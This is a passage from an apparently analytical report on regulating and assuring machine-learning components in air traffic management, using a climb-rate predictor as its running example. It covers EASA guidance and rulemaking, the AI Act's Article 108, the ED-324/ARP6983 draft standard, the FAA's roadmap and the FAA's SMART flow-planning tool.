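Issue 02 covers supervised learning, in which the model learns from labelled examples, and gives initial guidance for unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI and extends the guidance to Level 3. In reinforcement learning, a system practises and receives rewards for good results. A conflict-resolution tool could learn this way in a traffic simulator. It would have no fixed set of recorded answers to learn from, so the developer would have to show that the simulated scenarios were complete and realistic. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit knowledge, such as written separation rules. People can read that knowledge but may be unable to foresee every conclusion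 the system will draw.

For Level 3, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two forms of oversight in the draft. A remote human may step in when the system raises an alert, or the applicant may delegate oversight to an independent technical system that imitates a watchful human. The second option would differ considerably from current practice in ATM, where the safety argument for new tools often relies on the controller as the final safeguard.

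The same post describes a proposal called "net safety benefit". Safety assessments normally count the harm a system could do when it fails but give no credit for harm it prevents. Under the draft, if an applicant demonstrates that a system makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could grant a reduction of one assurance level, subject to a minimum and never for the most catastrophic failures. This would relax Issue 02, which allows no reduction for items inside a learned component.

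The idea has some merit for the climb model. If the old table misses more conflicts than the network does, refusing the network because its evidence is incomplete leaves controllers with the worse tool. But the applicant would have to prove the benefit with data from real operations, and in exchange could provide less evidence for everything else. An error in the estimated benefit would therefore weaken both the claim of benefit and the argument for requiring less evidence elsewhere. Under the draft, applicants could reportedly gather such data through "shadow operations", in which the new system runs but nobody acts on its output. This suits climb prediction well, because a provider could run the network beside the table for a year and compare both with what the aircraft did, without gaps in the records caused by controllers reacting to the network.

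Comments on the draft closed on 12 August 2026. The following month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was also moving ahead with binding requirements, first general ones and then versions for individual areas of aviation.

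## From European guidance to rules and an industry standard

European law does not yet have binding requirements specific to learned components in ATM. A service provider that installs one still has to argue that the change is safe under Regulation 2017/373, and the equipment may need a certificate under Regulation 2023/1768, but neither regulation distinguishes a neural network from other software. Two unfinished projects should fill this gap. EASA is turning its concept paper into formal requirements, because the EU's general law on AI leaves the regulation of AI in aviation to aviation law. EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a technical standard for developers, ED-324/ARP6983. EASA's guidance and the draft standard disagree on one important point, which is how high an assurance level a learned ground component may have.

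### How the AI Act reaches air traffic management

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Articles 8 to 15 (Chapter III, Section 2) cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The maker of an AI safety component for a lift, for example, will have to meet these requirements directly.

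The Act treats aviation differently. Section B of its Annex I lists laws for sectors with their own approval systems, and almost none of the high-risk provisions apply directly to AI in products under those laws. The civil aviation regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, is on the list, though its entry mentions only unmanned aircraft and their equipment. No other entry covers a ground tool like the climb predictor, so the Act places no direct high-risk duties on it either.

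The requirements apply indirectly, through Article 108, which adds nearly the same sentence to six articles of the civil aviation regulation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 108*). Each of those articles empowers the European Commission to adopt detailed rules for some part of aviation. The new sentence requires the Commission to take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it adopts such rules for AI systems that are safety components. A 2026 amendment added seven more articles.

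| Area of aviation | Articles of Regulation 2018/1139 | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness of aircraft | 17, 19 | Original Article 108 |
| ATM and air navigation services | 43, 47 | Original Article 108 |
| Unmanned aircraft | 57, 58 | Original Article 108 |
| Aircrew training organisations and simulators | 27 | 2026 amendment |
| Air operations | 31, 32 | 2026 amendment |
| Aerodromes | 36, 39 | 2026 amendment |
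| Air traffic controllers and their training | 50, 53 | 2026 amendment |

Article 108 has therefore covered ATM equipment from the start. The Commission used Article 47 to adopt Regulation 2023/1768, which sorts ground equipment into three classes, so any AI-specific change to those classes would trigger the duty.

The duty is limited, however. It falls on the Commission, so a provider or manufacturer cannot breach it. "Taken into account" also leaves the Commission free to adapt the requirements to aviation. The duty has no deadline, because it arises only when the Commission adopts rules. In 2026 the EU moved machinery into Section B too, but it ordered the Commission to write the AI requirements into machinery law and make them apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission has no such order for aviation. If EASA's rulemaking stalled, nothing in the AI Act would make the Act's high-risk requirements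 binding on an air traffic control tool.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Parliament and the Council signed the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 8 July 2026. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, calls the seven extra aviation articles a "technical correction". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an explanatory web page, likewise treats the aviation change as much narrower than the one for machinery. Existing aviation authorities keep their roles, so a provider will still deal with EASA and its national aviation authority. Article 108 itself has applied since 27 July 2026.

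The amendments also postponed until August 2028 the high-risk requirements for products covered by the laws in Annex I. This does not directly affect ATM tools, because those requirements never applied to them directly.

A new definition may matter more, because Article 108 concerns only "safety components". The amended Act defines these as components that fulfil a safety function, or whose failure endangers property or people's health and safety. The definition excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

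The climb predictor qualifies as a safety component on a plain reading when it feeds a conflict-detection tool, because that tool exists to keep aircraft apart. A flow-planning tool is harder to classify. Its maker could say it serves efficiency, but the regulator could treat it as a safety component because a bad forecast can overload a controller. Nobody has yet had to settle this for a real ATM tool under the new definition, and the answer will determine how much of flow planning the future aviation rules have to cover.

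The 2026 law also lets member states permit real-world testing of high-risk systems covered by Section B, under national frameworks that they must notify to the Commission. Such testing could help a provider gather evidence, but the wording of the aviation entry makes it doubtful that the provision covers ground-based ATM tools.

### The proposed specifications

EASA is responding to Article 108 with rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the task into four parts. EASA will first propose a general framework that addresses Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, and then write generic material on how to comply with it. The third part adapts the rules of the domains named in Article 108, and the fourth adapts those of other domains, such as aerodromes. The split between the last two parts is already out of date, because the July amendments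 brought aerodromes under the same duty.

EASA published the first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its full title, as given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), names three kinds of text: detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. A specification states what an applicant must achieve. An acceptable means of compliance describes one way to show this that EASA will accept, but applicants may propose another. Guidance material explains the other two. In a hypothetical example, a specification could require training data to represent the ODD. The acceptable means of compliance could be to divide the ODD into boxes and count the records in each, and the guidance material could explain when empty boxes are harmless.

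EASA issues all three by its own decision. To amend a regulation such as 2017/373, it has to send an opinion to the Commission, which then adopts the change. Even once adopted, the specifications in NPA 2025-07 would therefore not oblige a provider to do anything until a regulation for its domain referred to them. They are still closer to law than the concept paper, because they are written for a regulation to refer to.

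The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Levels 1 and 2 in EASA's scheme). EASA based the task on Issue 02 of the concept paper, which deals mainly with supervised learning, and did not add reinforcement learning or Level 3 to its draft guidance until seven months after the NPA. Even the proposed rules therefore do not cover a conflict-resolution tool trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

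The general standards cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA described what it expects for each in its September 2026 conference paper. For assurance, it expects broadly the learning assurance of Issue 02. For human factors, it wants the person to have a workable role, with suitable training, alerts, and means to override the system and recover from its errors. It warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

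Some of EASA's ethics objectives bear on safety, even for a climb predictor. The objectives cover personal data, unfair bias, environmental impact, gaps in staff competence and loss of skill, among other matters. Waller's slides from November 2025, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, relate them to the AI Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. The AI Act also requires developers to look for data biases that are likely to affect health and safety. If a climb model's training data includes few flights by a small airline, the model could make larger errors for that airline's aircraft, which would be both unfair and a safety problem. The data coverage checks in learning assurance should already detect this.

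Loss of skill probably matters more to a control centre, because the argument for a middle assurance level assumes that controllers will still notice a poor climb on radar. Waller shows EASA moving over-reliance from the ethics objectives to human factors. The move seems right for ATM, because a provider can study over-reliance in simulator trials, but an ethics assessment might produce little more than a statement that the provider has considered it.

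### The consultation and the second proposal

Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the consultation would last three months, but comments did not close until March 2026. On 10 September 2026, Ryan found that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments. EASA normally publishes comments alongside its replies, so there was no collected record of what manufacturers, service providers and controllers' organisations had objected to.

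In Issue 02, EASA asks for generalisation bounds that applicants may be unable to supply. Because Issue 02 is only guidance, an applicant and EASA can agree on something else. If EASA put the same demand into a specification and a regulation then referred to that specification, the applicant would have to meet it. EASA could avoid this by specifying a result, such as justified confidence in performance on new data, and leaving bounds to the acceptable means of compliance.

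The second proposal will matter more to service providers because it will apply the general framework to each aviation domain. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, but it had not appeared by September. For ATM, EASA intends to amend Regulation 2017/373 on service providers, Regulations 2023/1768 and 2023/1769 on ground equipment and the organisations that make it, and the regulation on controller licensing. It also lists the aviation rules on information security.

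These amendments will have to divide the work between the company that trains a model and the provider that uses it. Suppose a manufacturer trains the climb predictor on data from several countries and sells it to a provider in one of them. The manufacturer knows how it filtered the radar records and which versions of the model it rejected, but only the provider can observe how its controllers use the tool. The provider also knows that a local airline has begun to climb more slowly to save fuel. A manufacturer that must define the ODD alone may miss such local practice, while a provider that must show alone that the training data are adequate will need records that the manufacturer may regard as trade secrets. Under today's rules, the two have to settle the division of work by contract.

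The amendments will also have to deal with tools already in service, such as COAST's spacing models. They might let a provider keep an existing model without new evidence but require a full set of evidence when the provider retrains it. That would discourage retraining, even when traffic had changed and a new model would be safer.

### The industry standard: ED-324/ARP6983

Specifications of this kind set goals and leave much of the engineering detail to industry standards. ED-109A/DO-278A provides that detail for conventional ground software, and ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to provide it for learned components in both Europe and the United States. The new standard will matter at least as much in the United States, where the FAA relies heavily on industry standards.

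The joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, formed in 2019, includes manufacturers, authorities and universities. It presented the seventh draft of the standard at an FAA meeting in August 2025. Its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give the clearest public outline of the standard, but details may have changed since, because the committee was still collecting comments.

The draft applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ATM ground systems. Its central concept is the machine learning constituent, a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, which developers and authorities treat as a single entity for assurance. EASA's AI/ML constituent is essentially the same idea. A constituent can contain several software or hardware items. In the climb example, these might be the network and a separate program that prepares the weather data. A constituent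 can also be part of one item, for instance if the network is a single function inside a larger trajectory-prediction program. The boundary determines which parts of the system fall under the new standard and which fall under conventional assurance.

The life cycle begins with the ordinary hazard assessment, done outside the constituent, which sets the assurance level. Engineers then set system-level requirements for the constituent's performance and the quality of its data. After this conventional development work, the machine learning process begins. Developers prepare the data, then train and verify the model, much as in EASA's W-shaped process. They implement the model in software or hardware and return the constituent to the system for integration. The number of objectives and the evidence for them depend on the assurance level.

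The standard supplements ED-109A rather than replacing it. A ground system that uses the climb predictor would still contain a flight-plan processor, a display and the code that compares trajectories, and its developers would assure those under ED-109A or ED-153. Regulation 2017/373 would still govern the argument for the whole system. SAE International and EUROCAE present this as a deliberate choice to leave the existing standards unchanged and fill only the gap that machine learning creates. This has a practical advantage, because the authority that oversees a provider already knows how to review most of the system.

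The committee regards a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but "correct" no longer means what it did in the old standards. If conventional code returns a wrong climb rate for one temperature, it has a defect, which the developer must fix or formally record. A network inevitably returns some wrong climb rates. The draft treats safety in machine learning as performance at stated thresholds with an accepted level of error, so a network that meets its thresholds is correct despite these errors. The standard can be no better than those thresholds, because if they limit only the average error, a developer could complete every later step properly and still deliver an unsafe predictor.

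### Two different ceilings

The first issue of the standard covers assurance levels only up to level C for airborne software, AL3 in ED-109A and software assurance level 2 (SWAL 2) in ED-153. If the hazard assessment requires a more demanding level, the developer cannot use the standard. The committee says it set this limit because the technology is new.

This matches the limit in EASA's Issue 02 for airborne software but is one level higher for ground software. If a provider's hazard assessment put the climb predictor at SWAL 2, EASA's current guidance would rule it out even if its developer fully followed ED-324. At SWAL 3, the predictor would be within the limits of both documents.

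The committee's position is more consistent, since AL3 is the ground counterpart of airborne level C and EASA has not explained why a learned component on the ground should face a stricter limit than one in a cockpit. A hidden fault in a conflict-detection tool can affect many flights, because the tool serves a whole sector of aircraft at once. That could justify a stricter limit, but the hazard assessment should already account for it when it sets the level. EASA could remove the conflict by raising its limit once it has experience with less critical tools, or by recognising ED-324 only up to AL4 and SWAL 3. Until it does either, a ground developer should plan for the lower limit.

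### What the standard leaves out

The draft covers only supervised learning with weights that stay fixed in service. It excludes unsupervised learning, for which Issue 02 offers initial guidance, so it would not cover a model that groups radar tracks into typical routes without labelled examples. It also excludes reinforcement learning, which the committee intends to cover in a second issue along with other techniques.

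Information security and human factors are also out of scope. The committee has assigned them to separate subgroups, whose first task is to identify the concerns. Leaving out human factors may do little harm for an aircraft component that runs without much human involvement, but for ATM it removes a large part of the safety argument. The assurance level, which determines how much evidence ED-324 requires, often depends on controllers catching some of the tool's errors. If they catch fewer than the provider assumed, the developer will have done too little work on the model, and applying the standard would not expose the shortfall.

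### The moving publication date

The committee has been late from the beginning. It planned to publish its first report, the Statement of Concerns, within six months, but took at least sixteen months and published it in April 2021. A second report, on terminology, followed in December 2024.

An SAE ballot on the main standard ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then opened a draft to public comment from 1 August to mid-September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At that time the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. The standard was not published in June, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. The page lists the group's next meeting for 7 December.

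The supporting reports are delayed too. The committee had planned to publish its worked use cases in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now lists them for 30 June 2027, along with further supporting information and an analysis of gaps in the standard for reinforcement learning. The reports on human factors and information security are due with the standard. Even if ED-324 appears on time, its first users will have the objectives about six months before the official examples of how to meet them.

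Some of this delay is understandable, because manufacturers, authorities and academics have to agree on a text that both EUROCAE and SAE will publish, and answering 1,800 comments takes time. A standard with a serious mistake would also be hard to withdraw once companies had built products around it. But the delay also affects EASA's rules, because an acceptable means of compliance can only refer to a standard that exists.

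### What an applicant can use now

A provider that wants to introduce the climb predictor in 2027 has to work with texts of very different standing.

| Text | Standing | Use to an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/373 | Binding on service providers | Requires the safety argument for the change |
| Regulation 2023/1768 | Binding, with a transition until September 2028 | Determines whether the equipment needs a certificate, declaration or statement |
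| AI Act, Article 108 | Binding on the Commission | Indicates what future aviation rules must consider |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | EASA guidance | Offers the most complete basis for agreeing evidence |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Gives a first view of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; replies pending in September 2026 | Shows the likely form of the rules |
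| ED-324/ARP6983 | Unpublished draft | Helps with planning, but provides no finished standard to comply with |

The provider would build its argument under Regulation 2017/373, using ED-109A or ED-153 for the conventional code and evidence based on Issue 02 for the network. ED-109A's provision for alternative methods gives the provider a formal basis for offering that evidence. The authority does not have to accept the result, so the provider should agree the plan with the authority before training the model.

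EASA recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges. It suggests that authorities ask about the system's intended function and limits, the human role, the data sources, the validation evidence and the monitoring plan before discussing the approval route. Companies can also work with EASA on a use case through what it calls an innovation partnership contract. Such talks can reveal that an authority will not accept a proposed assurance level, but they do not commit it to approving the finished tool.

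Developers also need to consider the AI tools they use during development. EASA proposes that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the developer should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A manufacturer could therefore use an AI model to write the display code, provided that engineers independently verified all of it. If the manufacturer used a model to classify slow climbs as recording errors and delete them, it should qualify the model, because nobody would see what had been deleted.

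Following Issue 02 on data records and test sets now will involve some work that the final rules may not demand, but a developer that waits may have to collect the data and train the model again. If nobody kept a log, the developer cannot reconstruct which radar records an engineer discarded two years earlier. It also cannot restore the independence of a test set that it has already used to improve the model. It can write some other evidence later, such as a better description of the ODD or a comparison with the published text of ED-324.

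## The FAA's approach: existing rules, small steps and advisory tools

EASA has written new objectives for learned components and is turning them into rules. The FAA prefers to keep its existing rules, let companies try learned components where a failure would do little harm, and write general guidance once it has learned from those projects what evidence works. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in July 2024, sets out this position for aircraft. The agency has published much less about air traffic systems, which it buys and operates itself. The most prominent example of its practice there is SMART, an AI-supported flow-planning system that it launched around Washington in September 2026 and extended to the whole country 50 days later.

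### Seven principles

An advisory committee recommended a roadmap in 2022 because companies did not know how the FAA would judge AI in aircraft. The FAA then held technical meetings with industry through 2023 and into 2024, and settled on seven principles. It wrote them for aircraft, so the last column of this table only illustrates what they could mean for the climb predictor.

| Principle | What the FAA asks | Applied to the climb predictor |
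|---|---|---|
| Work within the aviation ecosystem | Use existing safety requirements and methods unless they prove inadequate | The ordinary hazard assessment sets the assurance level |
| Focus on safety assurance and safety enhancements | Leave wider social questions aside, but treat bias as a safety matter when it affects performance | Developers check whether errors are larger for some airlines |
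| Avoid personification | Treat AI as an algorithm or computer | The developer answers for a wrong climb rate |
| Differentiate between learned and learning AI | Use separate methods for fixed and changing components | Frozen weights allow assurance before service |
| Take an incremental approach | Update the methods with experience | The FAA agrees criteria for this tool first and generalises later |
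| Leverage the safety continuum | Gain experience in lower-risk uses | Flow planners use the model before controllers do |
| Leverage industry consensus standards | Adopt industry standards where they fit | Developers follow ED-324 once it exists |

The first principle matters most. American aircraft regulations require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. That wording applies whether a programmer or a training algorithm produced the software, so the FAA expects the regulations to work for learned components without changes. It has less confidence in the standards used to show compliance with them, because nobody can trace a trained network to its requirements.

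The FAA therefore proposes to treat the trained model as a mathematical function, and the software that computes the function as an entirely traditional product. For the climb predictor, existing standards already cover checking that the installed program does the network's arithmetic correctly. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that the function itself is safe to use, and the FAA says this will need supplementary guidance.

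One candidate for that guidance is a set of three "Overarching Properties" that the FAA has explored with NASA. A developer who uses them argues that the system has these properties, instead of showing that its engineers followed a prescribed process. Intent means the written requirements capture what people need from the system. Correctness means the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means any part of the system that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

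Test results could support a claim of correctness for the climb predictor, but innocuity is harder to show. Reviewers of conventional code can list the functions that no requirement called for and examine each one. A network has no separate functions, so reviewers would have to search for unwanted behaviour by trying inputs. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. It planned to finish a study of "aberrant" behaviour in learned components by the end of 2025, so that designers would know what kinds of failure to guard against.

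The FAA's principle against personification reflects a concern about responsibility. When automation takes over a task from a person, responsibility moves from that person to the system's designer, who must then state exactly what the human still has to do. Calling the system a "copilot" obscures this shift. It also suggests that the system will fail as a person would. A human colleague who had never seen a heavy aircraft climb on a very hot day might hesitate before estimating its climb rate, but a network produces an estimate as usual. The FAA also avoids the phrase "trust in AI", whereas EASA calls its framework "AI trustworthiness". The principle is also hard to reconcile with proposals to examine an AI agent as if it were a trainee controller.

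The roadmap assigns responsibility to "the system designer". On aircraft, that is clearly the manufacturer, which applies for approval of its design. In ATM, it is less clear who the designer of a ground tool is, because a contractor may train the model while the FAA's Air Traffic Organization connects it to other systems, writes the procedures and employs the people who use it.

The FAA also wants engineers to treat problems between people and automation as ordinary human-factors problems, unless AI adds risks that other automation lacks. This is sensible for familiar problems such as overreliance, which existed long before machine learning and which aviation has decades of research on addressing through design and training. But a learned tool may add a risk of its own, because its errors can concentrate in combinations of conditions that neither the user nor the developer has identified.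 It is much harder to train controllers to anticipate those errors than to teach them a known limitation, such as the old table ignoring aircraft weight.

### Learned AI and learning AI

The FAA uses "learned AI" to mean a component that stays fixed in service. Its developers train it beforehand and assure the finished version. "Learning AI" continues to change while people use it. Engineers often call these offline and online learning, but the FAA rejected those terms because "online" might suggest an internet connection.

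With learned AI, the developer has to assure one finished version. After approval, the developer monitors performance through the same programme it uses for other equipment. It may also collect new data and retrain, but it has to assure each new version before release. Learning AI has no finished version to examine, so the developer has to show that the learning process itself will never produce an unsafe version.

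The FAA warns that systems that keep learning in operation can degrade or absorb anomalous data. For example, if the climb predictor adjusted its weights after every flight, an airline that started climbing slowly to save fuel would gradually shift the model's predictions towards slower climbs, perhaps for other airlines' aircraft too. Within a month, the centre would be using a model that nobody had tested. The FAA suggests that such systems may need new regulations, such as active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. It gives them low priority, and in 2024 it expected research on how to assure them to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years.

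Models that developers retrain often but release as fixed versions fall in between. A climb predictor retrained every night and installed every morning would count as learned AI because it does not change during the day, but its developer would have only a few hours to assure each version. The FAA accepts that the need to assure each version limits how often developers can update a component, and asks for methods that match the assurance effort to the size of the change.

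A system's outputs can change even if it is not learning AI. The climb predictor's answer changes with the wind even when its weights are frozen. The FAA was less careful about this distinction in its earlier research plan for air traffic systems, which referred to the "evolving, non-deterministic nature of these algorithms" as if this applied to AI in general.

The roadmap includes one important fixed system, ACAS X, a family of standards for airborne collision-avoidance equipment. The FAA says that ACAS X's risk models came from machine learning and replaced logic that engineers had designed around particular scenarios. The equipment uses conventional code to look up its answers in finished tables, so it avoids some of the problems of a neural network. Engineers still had to check whether the tables gave good advice.

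### Why start where the risk is low

The FAA favors starting with low-risk uses because nobody yet knows which evidence is needed for which kind of component, and a single guideline for all of them might be unusable. Real projects should supply that knowledge, but few companies would start them if the FAA demanded the strictest evidence from the beginning. The experience needed for the harder cases would then never accumulate.

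The FAA allows for such projects through what it calls the safety continuum, in which society expects the highest level of safety from scheduled passenger flights and accepts more risk from experimental aircraft and small drones. Even within an airliner, some functions are much less critical than others. The FAA suggests starting with functions whose failure would have only minor effects, and moving to more critical ones with experience. For each project, it agrees criteria with the applicant in an "issue paper". The final criteria can become special conditions, similar to those EASA used for its early projects. The FAA would turn criteria that recur across several projects into general policy.

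The approach has two advantages over EASA's. An authority that waits for several projects before setting requirements is less likely to demand something impossible, as EASA may have done with generalisation bounds. It can also drop a failed method without amending a rule.

But a low-risk project gives a team only some of the experience it needs for a high-risk one. A team that builds a flow-planning tool will learn how to document its data, keep test flights out of the training data and notice when performance declines. It will learn much less about rare, dangerous errors, because the tool's assurance level does not require the team to look for them. Several years of satisfactory flow forecasts would be poor evidence that a similar network could safely decide which aircraft are in conflict.

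Agreeing criteria project by project also leaves everyone else unsure which methods the FAA will accept. The FAA acknowledges that this uncertainty keeps products off the market. To reduce it, the agency planned to issue a draft policy statement in late 2024 telling applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss the approval route early. It planned to issue a draft memo listing considerations at the same time, and position papers on particular uses in early 2026. It gave no date for advisory circulars, the documents in which it normally describes acceptable methods to the whole industry.

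The FAA estimated in 2024 that, with focused research, internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned components might be possible in three to five years (2027 to 2029), so the FAA and EASA currently reach similar practical conclusions. EASA writes its ceiling on assurance levels into its guidance, while the FAA applies a less formal one through its choice of projects.

### The gap for air traffic systems

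The roadmap covers aircraft and related systems used in flight. The head of the FAA's aviation safety branch, which regulates manufacturers and airlines, signed it. The roadmap mentions that AI could improve safety in ATM but excludes the use of AI "to improve the efficient use of airspace", which is the purpose of flow planning. The FAA said it was preparing a separate AI strategy for its other activities, including its work as a service provider.

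The nearest equivalent for ground systems is the research plan that Congress required in 2018. The FAA wrote it about five years ago, while EASA's first concept paper was still a draft. Under the plan, the FAA and NASA would first research what an approval framework needs, then test the framework on real applications, and finally work out how to introduce it. They intended to use their joint AI projects as the test cases.

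The framework would keep the existing software process and add steps to it, including a formal check on whether AI suits the task and an assessment of the risks specific to AI. The FAA also expected to change its requirements for testing and model validation, and to write technical checklists for its staff. It hoped these changes would let it approve new technology "with minimal additional effort".

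That hope is hard to reconcile with the gaps in existing practice that the FAA lists in the same plan. A reviewer of the climb predictor would have to examine data sets, which nobody had to do for the old table. Familiar procedures can make this work easier to organise, but they don't remove the need for it.

The FAA's plan only describes research that might lead to objectives, whereas EASA's Issue 02 already contains numbered objectives that an applicant can meet or fail to meet. In 2020, the FAA added an appendix on AI to its internal order on information security and privacy. The appendix lists ten evaluation factors and describes the levels at which AI systems can operate. Neither the plan nor the appendix provides a detailed method for assuring a learned component in an air traffic system.

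### How the FAA approves its own systems

A new air traffic system therefore goes through the FAA's usual internal process. The Air Traffic Organization starts with safety risk management. A panel describes the change, identifies hazards, estimates the severity and likelihood of their effects, and rates each risk as high, medium or low. It then decides which controls should reduce the risk. The severity of the hazards also helps determine the software's assurance level under DO-278A.

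In a hypothetical case, the panel might assess a flow-planning tool that recommends sending several flights through a sector to avoid thunderstorms. The sector's controllers can handle 15 aircraft at once, and the tool forecasts a peak of 14, but the actual peak is 20. The immediate effect is a heavy workload, and the more severe one is that an overloaded controller could miss a conflict. The panel can take some controls into account: local managers may reject the plan, existing traffic counts may reveal the overload in advance, and controllers can hold aircraft outside the sector.

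To rate the likelihood, the panel needs to know how often the tool underestimates traffic by five or more aircraft, especially in bad weather. The panel can work out part of the answer for conventional software by reading how the program calculates traffic, but for a learned forecast it has to rely on data. A good panel would therefore ask about training and test sets, even though the traditional process doesn't require it. A less experienced panel might decide that a planning tool can only cause delay, give the hazard a low rating and ask for little evidence.

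The panel's work goes into a safety risk management document, which explains why the risk is acceptable. Managers sign it to accept the remaining risk and to confirm that they will put the controls in place. A major acquisition also requires an in-service decision. After testing, a responsible official confirms that the system, its support and its users are ready, and authorises operational use.

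The Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, which supervises this process, belongs to the aviation safety branch, so its staff do not answer to the managers who want the system in service. It must approve the controls for hazards initially rated high, but the Air Traffic Organization can approve most lower-rated changes itself. The panel's first rating therefore affects both how much evidence the developers produce and who examines it.

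A European service provider answers to a national authority, whereas the American provider and its overseer both ultimately report to the FAA Administrator. That arrangement can work well for routine changes, but it is less likely to when the Administrator is the main supporter of the system under review.

### SMART: planning traffic before departure

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories. The Air Current reported early on that Administrator Bryan Bedford was personally leading the project and that Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence were competing for it. Air Space Intelligence won the contract, which the FAA announced on 22 June. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) reports that the contract is for $875 million over 12 years.

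That sum pays for two systems. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the first, Flow Management Data and Services, will become the core technology of the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. It will supply the data for balancing traffic with capacity. The second, SMART, is an enhancement within the first, intended to adjust schedules and routes before aircraft depart. The FAA hopes to find and relieve some bottlenecks weeks or months ahead.

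The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three large airports around Washington. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the system combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing. It identifies where traffic could exceed capacity hours or days later and recommends changes to schedules or routes. *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* (Daleo) reported that officials had planned to begin with en-route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. Aircraft at those heights are mostly cruising, and planners have more room to move them than near a runway.

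FAA specialists at a SMART center in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command center in Warrenton, according to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (Pope, 2026). The command center passes the recommendations to the facilities that control the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act.

The FAA's main public argument for SMART's safety is that the tool is advisory, so a person must review its recommendations before they take effect. SMART cannot send instructions to aircraft, and controllers keep full responsibility for separation. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls it a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. On EASA's scale, SMART would probably be Level 1B (support for a human decision).

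The argument is good but limited. A planner who receives a strange recommendation six hours ahead has time to compare it with other forecasts. If the recommendation is wrong and nobody notices, controllers can still see the extra traffic building in a sector and hold some of it back. Conflict alerts and airborne collision avoidance continue to work as before. By contrast, a learned conflict detector that misses a conflict five minutes ahead leaves far less time to recover.

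However, how well review works depends on what the reviewers can see. A local manager who knows the sector will probably recognise an implausible route, but may be unable to tell that a traffic forecast is too low, particularly if it combines 200 sources and no independent forecast is available. Similarly, if SMART's staffing data show two controllers working a sector and one is off sick, the plan may look reasonable to everyone in Washington and Warrenton, and the local facility would have to catch the mistake.

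Accounts also differ on who makes the final decision. Pope says local managers do. An Ars Technica report, which Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reproduces in part, says local controllers can accept or reject the recommendations. The difference matters because a manager chooses the plan, but a controller has to handle the resulting traffic. A controller who can reject the plan is an extra safeguard, and a much stronger check on the planning than one who can only handle the traffic after a manager has accepted the plan.

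### Which parts of SMART are learned?

The public documents do not specify what type of model SMART uses. In the fact sheet, the FAA says that SMART uses AI to analyse schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints, predict traffic flows, and identify conflicts before they occur. Shepardson (2026), in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, describes the technology as "predictive analytics", a term that covers anything from a neural network to an ordinary statistical forecast.

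In a system of this kind, a model could learn from past flights how far aircraft depart from their plans, or how much a line of thunderstorms reduces a sector's capacity. Conventional software could choose new routes by searching the options and comparing their costs. Engineers could then assure the search by tracing its code to requirements, and would need the newer methods only for the forecasts that feed it. If a network also ranked the options, they would have to examine its rankings too.

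It is equally unclear whether SMART is learned or learning AI in the FAA's sense. The FAA says SMART continuously updates its forecasts during the day, but both a fixed model receiving fresh weather data and a model that adjusts itself would do that. A fixed model is more likely, since the FAA regards learning AI as a research topic. However, the roadmap does not govern SMART, and the FAA has not said publicly that the weights stay fixed between approved versions.

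These details affect what outsiders can conclude from the trial. If the model is fixed, results from September are evidence about the version in use in November, provided traffic has not changed much. If the contractor retrained the model in between, those results are weaker evidence. If the forecasts came from an ordinary statistical model throughout, many of the objections to neural networks would not apply to SMART.

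### Fifty days from trial to nationwide use

The FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation around Washington before wider deployment. Counting from 21 September, that period would end on 20 December, but the agency moved faster. It extended SMART to the centers in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, and on 10 November it announced an expansion to all 22 air route traffic control centers, which handle en-route traffic across the country.

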